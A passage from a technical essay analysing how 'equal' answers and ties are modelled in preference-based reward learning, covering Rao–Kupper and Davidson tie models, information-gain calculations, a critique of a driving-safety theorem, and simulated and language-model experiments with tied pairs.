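Dividing P(first) by P(second) cancels D and leaves exp(Δ), whatever the value of ν_D. In Rao and Kupper's model, the same division gives

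$$\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = \frac{1 + \nu e^{\Delta}}{1 + \nu e^{-\Delta}}$$

which equals exp(Δ) only if ν is 1 or the gap is 0. With δ = 1 and a gap of 2, the odds are 15.4 to 1, while the axiom requires 7.4 to 1.

Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model differ in which answers "equal" replaces. At a gap of 2, the Bradley–Terry model, which has no equal button, gives "first" a probability of 0.88 and "second" a probability of 0.12. In Rao and Kupper's model, adding the button replaces 17% of the "first" answers and 60% of the "second" answers with "equal". In Davidson's model, it replaces the same share of both. That share is 36% if ν_D is 0.86, the value that gives the same tie rate as Rao and Kupper's model at a gap of 0.

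Breaking the axiom may be justified, because someone who picks the worse clip by mistake has probably seen little difference between the two. An equal button should therefore remove many of those mistakes but few of the correct answers. Rao and Kupper's model captures this effect, but Davidson's does not.

### Comparing the pulls

An equal answer moves the gap towards zero, and a "first" answer increases it. The table uses δ = 1 for Rao and Kupper's model and ν_D = 0.86 for Davidson's.

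| Treatment of ties | Pull of "equal", gap 0 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 | Pull of "first", gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Label of 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Squared penalty, weight 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Davidson | 0 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

A plain 0.5 label gives ties more influence relative to strict preferences than Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's does. At a gap of 2, it takes 3.2 "first" answers to offset one tie with the 0.5 label, 2.5 in Rao and Kupper's model and about one in Davidson's. An individual tie has the strongest pull in Rao and Kupper's model, as Chen and colleagues also observe in their comparison with Davidson's, but that model also strengthens the strict answers. Someone who answers "first" when they could have answered "equal" has perceived a gap above the threshold, which is stronger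 evidence than a "first" given without that option.

### What the wrong tie model costs

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the error from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the choices of people who follow Rao and Kupper's model but choose at random when they would otherwise report a tie. On average, this is the same as training on ties labelled 0.5. The fitted reward gap is too small by up to ln((1 + ν²)/(2ν)). When δ is 1, this limit is 0.43, and a true gap of 2 is fitted as 1.67.

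Dropping the ties widens the fitted gap instead of shrinking it. The remaining answers favour the first segment by 15.4 to 1, so the fitted gap is ln 15.4, or 2.74. If people instead follow Davidson's model, dropping the ties leaves the gap at exactly 2, because the choice axiom keeps the odds between the segments unchanged, while labelling ties 0.5 shrinks it to 1.07. Which treatment is less biased therefore depends on how people decide that two segments are equal.

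These errors matter less than their size suggests for a planner like DROP's, because it only ranks candidate manoeuvres, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change a ranking. Under Davidson's model, 0.5 labels shrink gaps of 2 and 4 both to about 53% of their true size. Under Rao and Kupper's model, they shrink the same gaps to 84% and 90%, which is only moderately uneven. With a few hundred answers, noise may well be a bigger problem than this bias.

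Both models also assume that the reward gap alone determines the chance of a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this assumption too simple for people's comparisons of chatbots. A single tie parameter produced errors of more than 10% on the ties, and letting the threshold vary with the pair of chatbots reduced those errors by two orders of magnitude. Driving clips could need something similar if, for example, people call blurred clips equal more readily than sharp ones.

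### Graded labels

The cross-entropy loss also accepts labels other than 0, 0.5 and 1. DROPJ uses five values: 1 or 0 when only one clip is safe, 0.75 or 0.25 when both are safe but one is preferred, and 0.5 for every pair that counts as equal.

Since the pull is p − μ, it vanishes when p equals μ, which happens at a gap of

$$\Delta = \ln \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}$$

The loss for a label of 0.75 is therefore lowest when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. For a label of 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops and the same network also has to fit other pairs.

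An ordinary preference in DROPJ thus raises the predicted gap in favour of the preferred clip when that gap is below 1.10, and lowers it when it is above. If the model predicts a gap of 2, for example, the answer pulls it down by 0.13. The target is still 1.10 when almost anyone would prefer the same clip, as in Kazantzidis and colleagues' example of one car that has barely moved and another that has taken a bend well.

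Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the option, which gives the label 0.75 a definite meaning. In DROPJ, the designer assigns 0.75 to every preference between safe clips, however obvious, to make performance count for less than safety, so the label does not represent a share of people.

The scale is also very uneven near its top. In a version of the game with obstacles, Kazantzidis and colleagues adjusted the priority of different hazards with labels such as 0.95 and 0.98, which correspond to gaps of 2.94 and 3.89. Raising the label by another 0.02, to 1, removes the limit on the gap.

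Treating all unsafe clips as equal means that a clip of a car on the grass throughout is labeled equal to one of a car that drives onto the grass partway through. If every step on the grass carries the same penalty, the first clip must have the lower total reward, so a reward summed over steps cannot fit both that penalty and the 0.5 label. The equal answer also provides no incentive to return to the road quickly, so the reward model has to learn that preference from other pairs.

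### The theorem on safety

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". In the proof, they divide the pairs into those with at least one unsafe clip and those with none. Preferences based on safety have labels further from 0.5, so they produce a larger gradient when the model is uncertain. At p = 0.5, the gradient's magnitude is 0.5 for a safety preference and 0.25 for an ordinary one. They conclude that the model will fit the safety preferences first and that this will lead to safer behaviour.

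The calculation is correct, but it only covers the model's response to a single pair when p is near 0.5. Once p exceeds 0.875, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.95, the ordinary preference has the larger gradient because it now reduces the gap towards 1.10. Pairs in which both clips are unsafe have a label of 0.5, so their gradient is zero when p = 0.5, even though the proof includes them among the safety pairs.

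The number of pairs also matters. Three ordinary preferences have a larger combined effect on training than one safety preference at p = 0.5, and the theorem does not limit how many ordinary preferences there can be. In the driving data, the counts happened to favour safety. Of the 600 pairs that two people judged, 325 involved an unsafe clip, 103 did not, and both people skipped the rest.

A guarantee about the planner's choices would have to show that every safe manoeuvre gets a higher predicted total than every unsafe one, including manoeuvres unlike any in the clips. It would also have to allow for errors in the world model and in people's answers. The theorem does none of this, and in the experiments DROPJ's safety broke down when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

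DROPJ prioritizes safety by weakening the ordinary preferences rather than strengthening the safety ones, which the theorem's wording also obscures. In DROPe, a preference for a safe clip over an unsafe one already has a label of 1, and Kazantzidis and colleagues note that raising DROPJ's label for ordinary preferences from 0.75 to 1 makes the two methods effectively equivalent. Weakening them is a reasonable way to set a priority, but it means that any gain in safety may come with some loss of performance.

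## How much an answer can tell about the reward

Information theory measures how much an answer reveals about the reward, in bits. This is separate from how far the answer moves the reward model, which the training objective determines. The calculation suggests that including an "equal" button usually adds a little information but can also remove some.

### Information gain

Entropy measures how hard an answer is to predict. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each. A certain answer has an entropy of 0, two equally likely answers have 1 bit, and an 88–12 split has 0.53 bits. The information gain of a question is

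$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\,H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward})\,\right]$$

H(answer) is the entropy of the answer for a learner that does not yet know the reward function. The other term is the entropy that would remain if the learner did know it, averaged over the reward functions that are still possible. Bıyık and colleagues interpret the first term as the learner's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the person's. A good question has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. The difference between the two terms also equals how much the answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

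Researchers still choose questions this way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the criterion to pick pairs of robot trajectories, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical for neural-network reward models.

*Improving through Interaction* (2026) shows that the learner is most uncertain when its current best estimate gives both clips the same reward, and the person is least uncertain when the clips are as different as possible. The criterion therefore gives the highest scores to pairs that look equal to the learner but not to the person, so a method that selects pairs this way should receive few "equal" answers. DROP and DROPe draw their pairs at random, so how they treat near-equal pairs matters more.

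### Identical clips and volume removal

Suppose a person must choose between two copies of the same clip. The reward gap is 0 under every reward function, so the choice is a coin toss whatever the person wants. The answer has 1 bit of entropy whether or not the reward is known, so the information gain is 0.

The gain is still 0 with an "equal" button. An indifference threshold δ of 1 raises the entropy to 1.53 bits, but it raises both terms of the gain by the same amount.

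An older criterion, volume removal, nevertheless ranks identical clips as high as any pair can go. It treats the possible reward functions as a volume and looks for the question whose answer is expected to remove the most. For a question with answers a, the score works out as

$$V = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2$$

where P(a) is the probability of an answer averaged over the possible reward functions. With two answers, V is at most 0.5, and identical clips reach that maximum. So does a pair for which half the reward functions make "first" almost certain and the other half make "second" almost certain. That pair yields nearly 1 bit and the identical clips yield none, yet they get the same score, because V depends only on the average probabilities. Nothing in it subtracts the person's own uncertainty.

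Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give a less extreme example. A car has to learn how fast to merge, between 20 and 30 miles per hour. A naive learner asks whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1, which splits the range in half, but no passenger could feel the difference. According to the 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal works in practice only because the search tends to stop at a locally best question before it finds the worthless question.

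They also note that an "About Equal" option stops identical clips from being the best question, but this depends on the threshold δ. It is true at the threshold of 1 that they used, where identical clips score 0.642 and the pair in the next example scores 0.665. If δ is ln 2, about 0.69, a person shown identical clips gives each of the three answers a third of the time, so V reaches its three-answer maximum of two thirds and identical clips again get the highest possible score.

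### A worked example

Suppose the learner assigns probability 1/3 to each of the reward gaps −2, 0 and 2 for some pair. The person follows the threshold model with δ = 1.

| True gap | Forced choice: first / second | Entropy | Equal button: first / equal / second | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 / 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.22 / 0.73 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.46 / 0.27 | 1.53 |
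| 2 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.22 / 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Unknown | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.35 | 1.58 |

For the forced choice, the person's average uncertainty is (0.53 + 1.00 + 0.53)/3 = 0.68 bits, so the gain is 1.00 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits. With the equal button, it is (1.02 + 1.53 + 1.02)/3 = 1.19 bits, and the gain is 1.58 − 1.19 = 0.39 bits.

Suppose the person can answer "equal" but the learner discards those answers. The person answers "first" or "second" 70% of the time, and each such answer reduces the uncertainty about the gap by 0.52 bits, so the average gain per question is 0.36 bits. The other 30% of answers are "equal" and would each reduce the uncertainty by only 0.10 bits, so using them would add the remaining 0.03 bits per question.

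So more than half of the improvement over the forced choice comes from the "equal" button's effect on the other two answers. People press it when they are unsure, which leaves fewer mistakes among the strict preferences. An "equal" answer is only weak evidence here that the gap is zero. It raises that probability from 33% to just 51%, because people with this threshold also call many unequal pairs equal.

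People skip near-equal pairs in DROP, so it already has the cleaner strict preferences and corresponds to the 0.36. DROPe corresponds to the 0.39, which is about 8% more per question, but its answers took about 4% longer in the driving experiment. If real users resemble this example, the difference between the two methods should be small and hard to detect.

Keeping the equal answers gives more information per question asked. Discarding them appears to give more per stored label, at 0.52 bits against 0.39, because the discarded answers are no longer counted. A comparison at "500 labels each" would therefore favour the method that discards equal answers.

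The numbers depend on how common near-equal pairs are. If the gap is 0 with probability 80%, and −2 or 2 with probability 10% each, the forced choice gives 0.095 bits and the three-way answer 0.133. Both are lower than before because the learner has less to find out, but the button's advantage grows from 24% to 41%. Randomly drawn half-second clips of driving may well be closer to this case.

### When a third answer removes information

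Suppose instead that the gap is either −0.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The learner knows that the clips are close and only needs to find out which is better. The answer "equal" has the same probability under both gaps, so the learner learns nothing from it.

A forced choice picks the better clip 62% of the time and yields 0.044 bits of information. With an "equal" button and δ = 1, the person answers "equal" 44% of the time, but the strict answers are right 67% of the time, so the information rises slightly to 0.050 bits. With δ = 3, the strict answers are right 72% of the time, but only about one answer in ten is strict, so the information falls to 0.015 bits, a third of the forced-choice amount.

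An extra option can make an answer less informative, because the three-way answer leaves out some information that the two-way one contains. In the threshold model, a person who has to choose follows even a faint leaning, and faint leanings are right slightly more often than not. If the person can press the equal button instead, the learner doesn't see these leanings. It does find out something about the size of the gap, but that is useless in this case because the size is already known.

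The result changes if people have no such leaning and guess instead, as Liu, Ge and Zhu assumed. One could then reproduce people's forced choices exactly by taking the three-way answers and tossing a coin for every "equal". A coin toss cannot add information about the reward, so under this assumption the button never makes the answer less informative.

| Possible gaps | δ | Forced choice, following faint leanings | Forced choice, guessing | "Equal" discarded | "Equal" used |
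|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The value of offering "equal" therefore depends largely on whether someone who presses it could have chosen better than chance. Researchers could test this easily by asking people to choose anyway after each "equal" and checking whether those choices match their answers to a repeat of the question or the ranking given by a trusted reward. The calculation also assumes a known δ. If δ is unknown, an "equal" could mean that the reward gap is small or that this person rarely states a preference. Bıyık and colleagues extend their method to estimate each person's unknown threshold along with the reward.

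### Differences that people miss

A person may also press "equal" because they overlooked something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the chance of preferring an option is a logistic function of βΔ, where β measures how much attention the person gives to the relevant difference. (The full model also allows for a habitual bias towards one answer.)

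If β is 0 and there is no bias, the answers split evenly and have the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but they contain no information about the reward. When β is small, the information grows with the square of β. In the three-gap example, halving β reduces the information gained from a forced choice from 0.32 bits to 0.11.

Uneven attention can even produce a wrong ranking from answers that are mostly right. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is easy to notice next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs A's narrow wins. More answers of the same kind would not correct the ranking. This is a version of Xing's example.

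Xing's model has no "equal" answer, but it fairly clearly implies that a person who misses the moment when a wheel touches the kerb will sincerely call the two clips equal, and that training will then pull the clips' predicted rewards together. A skip button helps only if the person realises that they cannot judge. For hidden differences, longer or sharper clips would probably help more than another button.

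### Three categories and three answers

The most information an answer can convey depends only on the number of options. With two options, an answer conveys at most 1 bit. With three, it conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, whether the options are "first", "equal" and "second" or the sparse labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the one-bit limit to argue for asking people for multi-level ratings instead of binary comparisons.

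The ceiling doesn't measure how much information an answer gives about the reward. Answers about identical clips, for example, have an entropy of 1.53 bits but reveal nothing about it. Sparse labels have the same ceiling as a three-way comparison, and each took less than a quarter of the time in the driving experiment, but this doesn't show that they give more information about the reward in a given time.

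Labels for neighbouring video frames also convey less information than their ceiling allows. In ReQueST and DROS, a person gives 49 labels to a segment of 50 steps, which lasts about 1.5 seconds. The ceiling for 49 separate labels is 78 bits. But if the label changes at most once in a segment, say when the car leaves the road, only 291 sequences of labels are possible, and all 49 together can convey at most 8.2 bits. Real segments may change more often, because "good" and "neutral" alternate as the car crosses from tile to tile, but most labels will still repeat the one before.

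Comparisons overlap too, especially when the same steps appear in several segments. If the answers are independent once the reward is known, a set of them yields at most the sum of the information each would yield alone. Bıyık and colleagues use this property to derive a rule for when to stop. They subtract from each question's information gain a penalty for asking it, and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question, because no later question could make up the loss.

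Comparisons are better than ratings for making fine distinctions, an advantage the ceiling does not reflect. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that a detailed ranking needs far fewer comparisons than ratings, even when people never make mistakes. Two items receive different ratings only if a boundary between categories falls between them, so the paper's method finds users whose boundaries lie in different places. A single labeller with fixed boundaries would rate two good steps "good" every time, and more labels from that person would not show which step was better.

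### Levels and differences

Sparse labels place each step at an absolute level. Comparisons only place segments relative to each other.

Equal answers are the clearest example of what a preference label leaves out. Under the instructions that Kazantzidis and colleagues gave for DROPe, a person presses "equal" when both cars stay on the road and cover about the same distance without a difficult turn. They also press it when both cars stay on the grass, or when both drive onto it. All these pairs get a preference label of 0.5, so the label doesn't distinguish two good drives from two bad ones.

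The safety questions in DROPJ distinguish a pair of unsafe clips from a pair of equally good safe clips, but DROPJ labels both pairs 0.5. It maps six sets of answers to five labels, and the two sets that share a label are the ones that differ most in absolute level. A reward model could use the safety answers directly, for example as a second training target, but DROPJ does not do this.

The missing level does not affect which manoeuvre DROP's planner chooses, because the candidates are all equally long and adding a constant to every step raises their totals equally. The level matters when the options differ in length. If one route earns 6 in 10 steps and another earns 5 in 15 steps, adding 1 to every step changes the totals to 16 and 20, and the agent now prefers the slower route.

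When every option may be bad, a planner trained on comparisons picks the least bad manoeuvre, but its score does not show whether that manoeuvre is acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) addresses the same problem in language models by adding an "outside option" that people can choose instead of a response. The reward is then the log-odds of choosing the response over that option, so it is positive for good responses and negative for bad ones. For driving, the outside option might be stopping the car. Two clips of clean driving would then score above zero and two clips of driving on the grass below it, even if the person judged the clips in each pair equal.

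Sparse labels lose information about how well the car drives. With fixed values, every new tile earns the same reward whether the car takes the bend neatly or skids through it, and a single frame may not show the difference anyway. This loss matters when most behaviour is acceptable and the aim is to find the best of it, but it matters little when the task is mainly to avoid a few states that are easy to recognise.

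People's standards may also vary between situations, and comparisons can cancel out that variation. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this with numerical ratings, which can be used to train a model either directly or through the differences between ratings in the same situation. If a rater is harsher in some situations, the harshness affects all options there equally, so it doesn't change the differences. But differences can be noisier, and they contain little information if the options recorded in one situation are nearly all alike.

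Neither approach was always better. In a simulated task with 200 situations and eight actions in each, the ratings led to better decisions when standards did not drift, but the differences became the better choice as the drift grew. In a test on language models, with other reward models as raters, the differences did better once each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. At 512 responses per prompt, they reduced the loss from choosing a worse response by 10% to 24%.

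The cancellation works only if both options come from the same situation. DROP pairs its segments at random, so one clip may show a straight stretch of road and the other a sharp bend. DROP's instructions tell people to prefer a clip with a difficult turn over one where nothing interesting happens. Such an answer partly reflects where the car was rather than how well it drove, and taking differences does not remove the effect of location.

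### Which comparisons teach the most

Information gain gives equal weight to all information about the reward. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many sets of reward parameters lead to the same behaviour, so distinguishing between them wastes the person's time. A parameter that affects only a few rare trajectories also counts as much as one that affects nearly all of them. Their method instead picks questions so that the reward functions still plausible after the answer should agree on something useful, such as the ranking of trajectories. It beat information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

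*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, February 2026) analyses this kind of accuracy, measured as the share of test pairs that a learned reward puts in the right order. It identifies two properties that determine how much data is needed to order the pairs correctly. These are the margin, which is the size of the true reward gaps, and connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link all the options that matter in the test.

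The argument starts from a simple fact. If the error in a predicted gap is smaller than the true gap, the predicted order is right. With high probability, this leads to a bound of the form

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \max_{k}\left[\,P(|\Delta^*| \ge k) - \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda}\,\right]$$

Here Δ* is the true gap of a test pair, k is a cutoff for that gap, λ is the connectivity, and C shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the model. A higher cutoff makes the error term smaller, but fewer pairs have gaps that large. Suppose 90% of pairs have a gap of at least 1, and C/λ is 0.1. The bound is then at least 80%. Halving every gap lowers the bound as much as dividing the connectivity by four, and in this example the same calculation would then give 50%.

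An experiment with 16 artificial items supported the claim about margins. Pukdee and colleagues kept the true order of the items but spread their scores evenly, so that no two were very close. A small neural network then learned the order much more accurately from few comparisons, and the improvement was greatest for the pairs that had been closest. The advantage shrank with more data.

Connectivity was a less reliable guide to accuracy. Both were low when the losing items came almost entirely from the worst or the best of the 16, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

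The researchers also trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four language-model datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. The model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate, at 82%. The model trained on SHP, which had the smallest margins of the other three datasets, reached 78%. The models trained on two safety datasets, which had larger margins but much lower connectivity, reached 74% and 75%. Ranking these three datasets by margin alone would have wrongly put SHP last, though four datasets is a small sample.

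The margin result does not show that near-equal pairs are useless for training. The margin in the bound applies to the pairs used to test the reward, and a pair with no true gap has no right order to learn. The theory also covers only strict preferences. One reason to keep equal answers is that they connect clips that nobody compared directly. If a person calls two clips on the road, A and B, equal, calls two clips on the grass, C and D, equal, and prefers A to C, then B must be better than D. Without the equal answers, nothing would link B to D.

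For a list of separate items, λ reduces to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how well connected the graph is. If each answer counts as one link, λ in this example is 0 without the equal answers and 0.59 with them. The same chain also recovers what the 0.5 label loses, because the single comparison of A with C shows which equal pair is better. A neural network can partly replace such links by detecting that B resembles A, so equal answers should help most when there are few answers and the equal clips look different.

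## Experiments with simulated or constructed equal answers

An "equal" button usually adds a little information, measured in bits, mostly because it makes the strict preferences less noisy. Testing this with people is expensive, so most researchers have either replaced the person with a program that has access to the true reward or built tied pairs from an automatic quality score.

### Simulated users who fit the learner's model

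The experiments by Bıyık and colleagues in 2019 are the most informative here. They used four tasks: an abstract linear system, a car sharing the road with another car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the trajectory, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and the learner has to find the weights. For each task, the researchers drew 100 sets of weights at random, and a program with those weights answered the questions according to the threshold model, with δ = 1. They measured success by the average cosine between the true weights and the learner's current guesses, which is 1 when they all point in the same direction.

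The learner found the weights in fewer questions when the simulated users could answer "About Equal", whether it chose its questions by information gain or by volume removal. The users also picked the worse trajectory less often.

The fall in wrong answers follows from the model and would have happened in any task. At a reward gap of Δ, a simulated user who has to choose picks the worse option with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ)). With the button, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(Δ + δ)), which is always smaller. If the features vary independently and the gaps are roughly normal, the scaling that Bıyık and colleagues used gives two random trajectories a typical gap of about 1.4. A forced choice between them is then right 73% of the time and wrong 27% of the time. With the button, 52% of all answers are right, 13% are wrong and 35% are "equal", so the button also replaces many right answers.

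Faster learning could come from fewer mistakes or from the information in the equal answers. Bıyık and colleagues separated the two with another experiment, in which all the simulated users could answer "About Equal". One learner used these answers, while the other ignored them and removed those questions from its pool so that it would not ask them again. Using the answers improved learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, under both ways of choosing questions. It made very little difference in the linear system, and the researchers do not explain why.

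This is the closest simulated counterpart to comparing DROPe with DROP, since the only change is whether near-equal pairs stay in the training data. But the learner had advantages that DROPe lacks. Its model of how users decide that two options are equal was exactly correct, including the value of δ, and it trained on the probability of a tie instead of a 0.5 label. It also chose its own questions and learned only a few weights, whereas DROPe draws pairs at random and trains a neural network.

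Bıyık and colleagues relaxed one of these advantages. They gave each simulated user a different threshold δ between 0 and 2, and told the learner only that δ could not be negative. The learner estimated δ together with the weights. It learned more slowly than a learner that knew δ, but faster than one that relied on forced choices. This is reassuring, because nobody knows a real person's threshold in advance. However, the learner still had the right formula, and δ was the only number it had to estimate besides the weights.

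User studies also compared information gain with volume removal. They had 15 participants for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Participants had to choose a side every time, so the studies provide no direct evidence about an equal option. After each question, participants reported whether they could tell the two options apart. With volume removal, they could not tell the options apart in several pairs, but the learning algorithm treated their choices on those pairs like any others.

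### A teacher with a sharp threshold

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, provides simulated teachers with different human weaknesses. One gives more weight to the end of a segment, another makes random mistakes, and another skips a pair if neither segment earns enough reward. The "equal" teacher, as *RIME* (2024) describes it, is deterministic. It returns a label of 0.5 when the segments' summed rewards differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise prefers the segment with more reward.

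Liu, Xu and colleagues used this teacher to test their squared penalty on tied pairs, in ten simulated control tasks. They set the threshold with B-Pref's rule:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \text{average return} \times \frac{\text{segment length}}{\text{episode length}}$$

The return is the total reward of an episode, so the threshold is a tenth of the average reward for a segment. If an agent earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it earns 25 on average in a 50-step segment, and the teacher calls two segments equal if their rewards differ by less than 2.5. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so a difference large enough to produce a preference early in training may be treated as a tie later.

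Under this rule, the teacher calls two segments equal whenever both earn zero reward, which matters in tasks where most behaviour earns nothing. In Point_mass_easy, the agent steers a ball to a target in the centre, and Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with two runs that both miss it. Many of the ties in such a task presumably mean that both segments failed, not that both were good. B-Pref's skipping teacher would discard the same pairs.

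They added the penalty to four existing methods (PEBBLE, RUNE, MRN and SeqRank) and trained each version with five random seeds. The feedback was not one-shot, because the agents kept training while the teacher answered 200 to 1,000 questions. However, they drew the pairs uniformly at random from the agent's experience, much as in DROP.

The average return was higher with the penalty in all 40 combinations of task and method. Liu, Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 27.34%, excluding the two tasks with extreme values. A few large improvements raise that average, and the median gain over the same 32 combinations is about 17%.

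The two tasks they left out had gains of 40,490% and 3,188%. These enormous percentages come from dividing by almost nothing:

| Base method | Point_mass_easy, without | With | Hopper_hop, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 1.3 | 677 | 0.2 | 20 |
| RUNE | 1.1 | 165 | 3.0 | 15 |
| MRN | 1.6 | 718 | 3.9 | 20 |
| SeqRank | 0.8 | 414 | 28 | 43 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 897 | | 254 | |

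On Point_mass_easy, the average return rose from about 1 to about 494, roughly half the return of an agent with the true reward. This is a real success, and that comparison describes it better than a percentage gain would. On Hopper_hop, the average rose from 9 to 25, while an agent with the true reward earned 254, so the agents still failed at the task despite a large relative gain.

With only five seeds, most of the individual results are noisy. Liu, Xu and colleagues included an agent trained on the true reward as an upper bound, but in one of the ten tasks it earned 248, less than half of what any of the four methods earned from preferences. They also adjusted the weight of the penalty in six of the 40 combinations of method and task, while the versions without the penalty had no equivalent tuning. These problems don't make it likely that all 40 improvements are due to chance, but they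 do make the size of the gain uncertain.

Liu, Xu and colleagues report a significant positive rank correlation between the share of equal answers in a task and the gain from the penalty. The tasks with the most and the fewest equal answers fit this pattern. In Point_mass_easy, which had the most, fewer than 5% of the answers were strict preferences. In the task with the fewest, under 5% of the answers were equal, and the average gain was 3%. But when a task has many equal answers, the original method has few strict preferences to learn from, so its return is low and even a small improvement looks large as a percentage. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how badly the original methods did.

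### Did the original methods drop the ties?

These gains are hard to interpret because Liu, Xu and colleagues do not state how PEBBLE and the other methods treated equal answers when run without the penalty. They write that previous methods "largely ignored" equal preferences, which suggests that the original methods dropped the tied pairs. But the methods could also have trained on those pairs, because the teacher labels a tie as 0.5 and the cross-entropy loss that all four methods use accepts that label without any change.

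If the original methods dropped the ties, the experiment shows that keeping them helps. On Point_mass_easy, those methods would have learned from fewer than 20 strict preferences out of 400 answers, so they would be expected to fail. If they trained on 0.5 labels instead, both versions used the equal answers, and the gain would show that the penalty, or the larger weight it leaves to each strict preference, works better than a plain 0.5 label. That result would provide no evidence for an equal button, and it would count slightly against DROPe, which uses the plain label.

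Liu, Xu and colleagues did not compare the equal answers with forced choices in either case. A simulated teacher forced to choose would always correctly pick the segment with the higher reward, even when the difference is tiny. Its choices might well be more informative than ties, at least where the rewards differ.

When Bhamidipaty and colleagues repaired world models, they found little difference between dropping ties and labelling them 0.5, but they used only five seeds in each of three small environments. The largest change was in Sokoban, where including the ties reduced the error from 0.115 to 0.086 when they spread the comparisons evenly, but increased it from 0.078 to 0.085 when they targeted the comparisons. Most of the differences lay within the confidence intervals. The program also declared a tie only when both candidates had exactly the same error. If dropping and labelling differ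 as little for reward models, the large gains on Point_mass_easy must come partly from the penalty itself. But they may well differ more for reward models, because few of the ten control tasks resemble these puzzles.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained on equal answers alone. They report that this helped, though less than training on strict preferences alone. The improvement is hard to attribute to the equal answers, because a constant reward fits them all. Some of it may come from pre-training, since they used PEBBLE's settings throughout, and PEBBLE pre-trains the agent before any preferences arrive.

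### Tied pairs in language-model training

In 2024, two groups added ties to language model training. Neither had many ties from human annotators, so both constructed their own.

The experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training, multiplied by a constant β. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point.

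Chen and colleagues tested translation and summarization. For each sentence to translate, they had a language model generate 32 versions and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two versions with the closest scores as a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For summaries, they trained a model on an existing set of comparisons, then used it to find the pair with the smallest predicted reward gap for each post and labeled that pair a tie. This turned about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the data, into ties.

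Plain DPO cannot accept a tie, so Chen and colleagues picked a winner for each tied pair, which amounts to a forced choice. In translation, they picked the version with the very slightly higher score. Their experiments therefore cover forcing a choice on a near-equal pair, discarding the pair, and treating it as a tie under Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's model. They did not test a label of 0.5.

| Treatment of tied pairs | Best win rate of summaries | Best Chinese–English score | Lowest distance from the starting model at that score |
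|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 71.5% | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| Forced choice | 69.5% | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| Tie, Rao–Kupper | 68.0% | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Tie, Davidson | 71.5% | 67.1 | 13.3 |

The win rate is measured against 256 human-written summaries, with another model as the judge. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. The table leaves out one translation model that scored 67.7 by producing translations three times too long, which BLEURT did not penalize.

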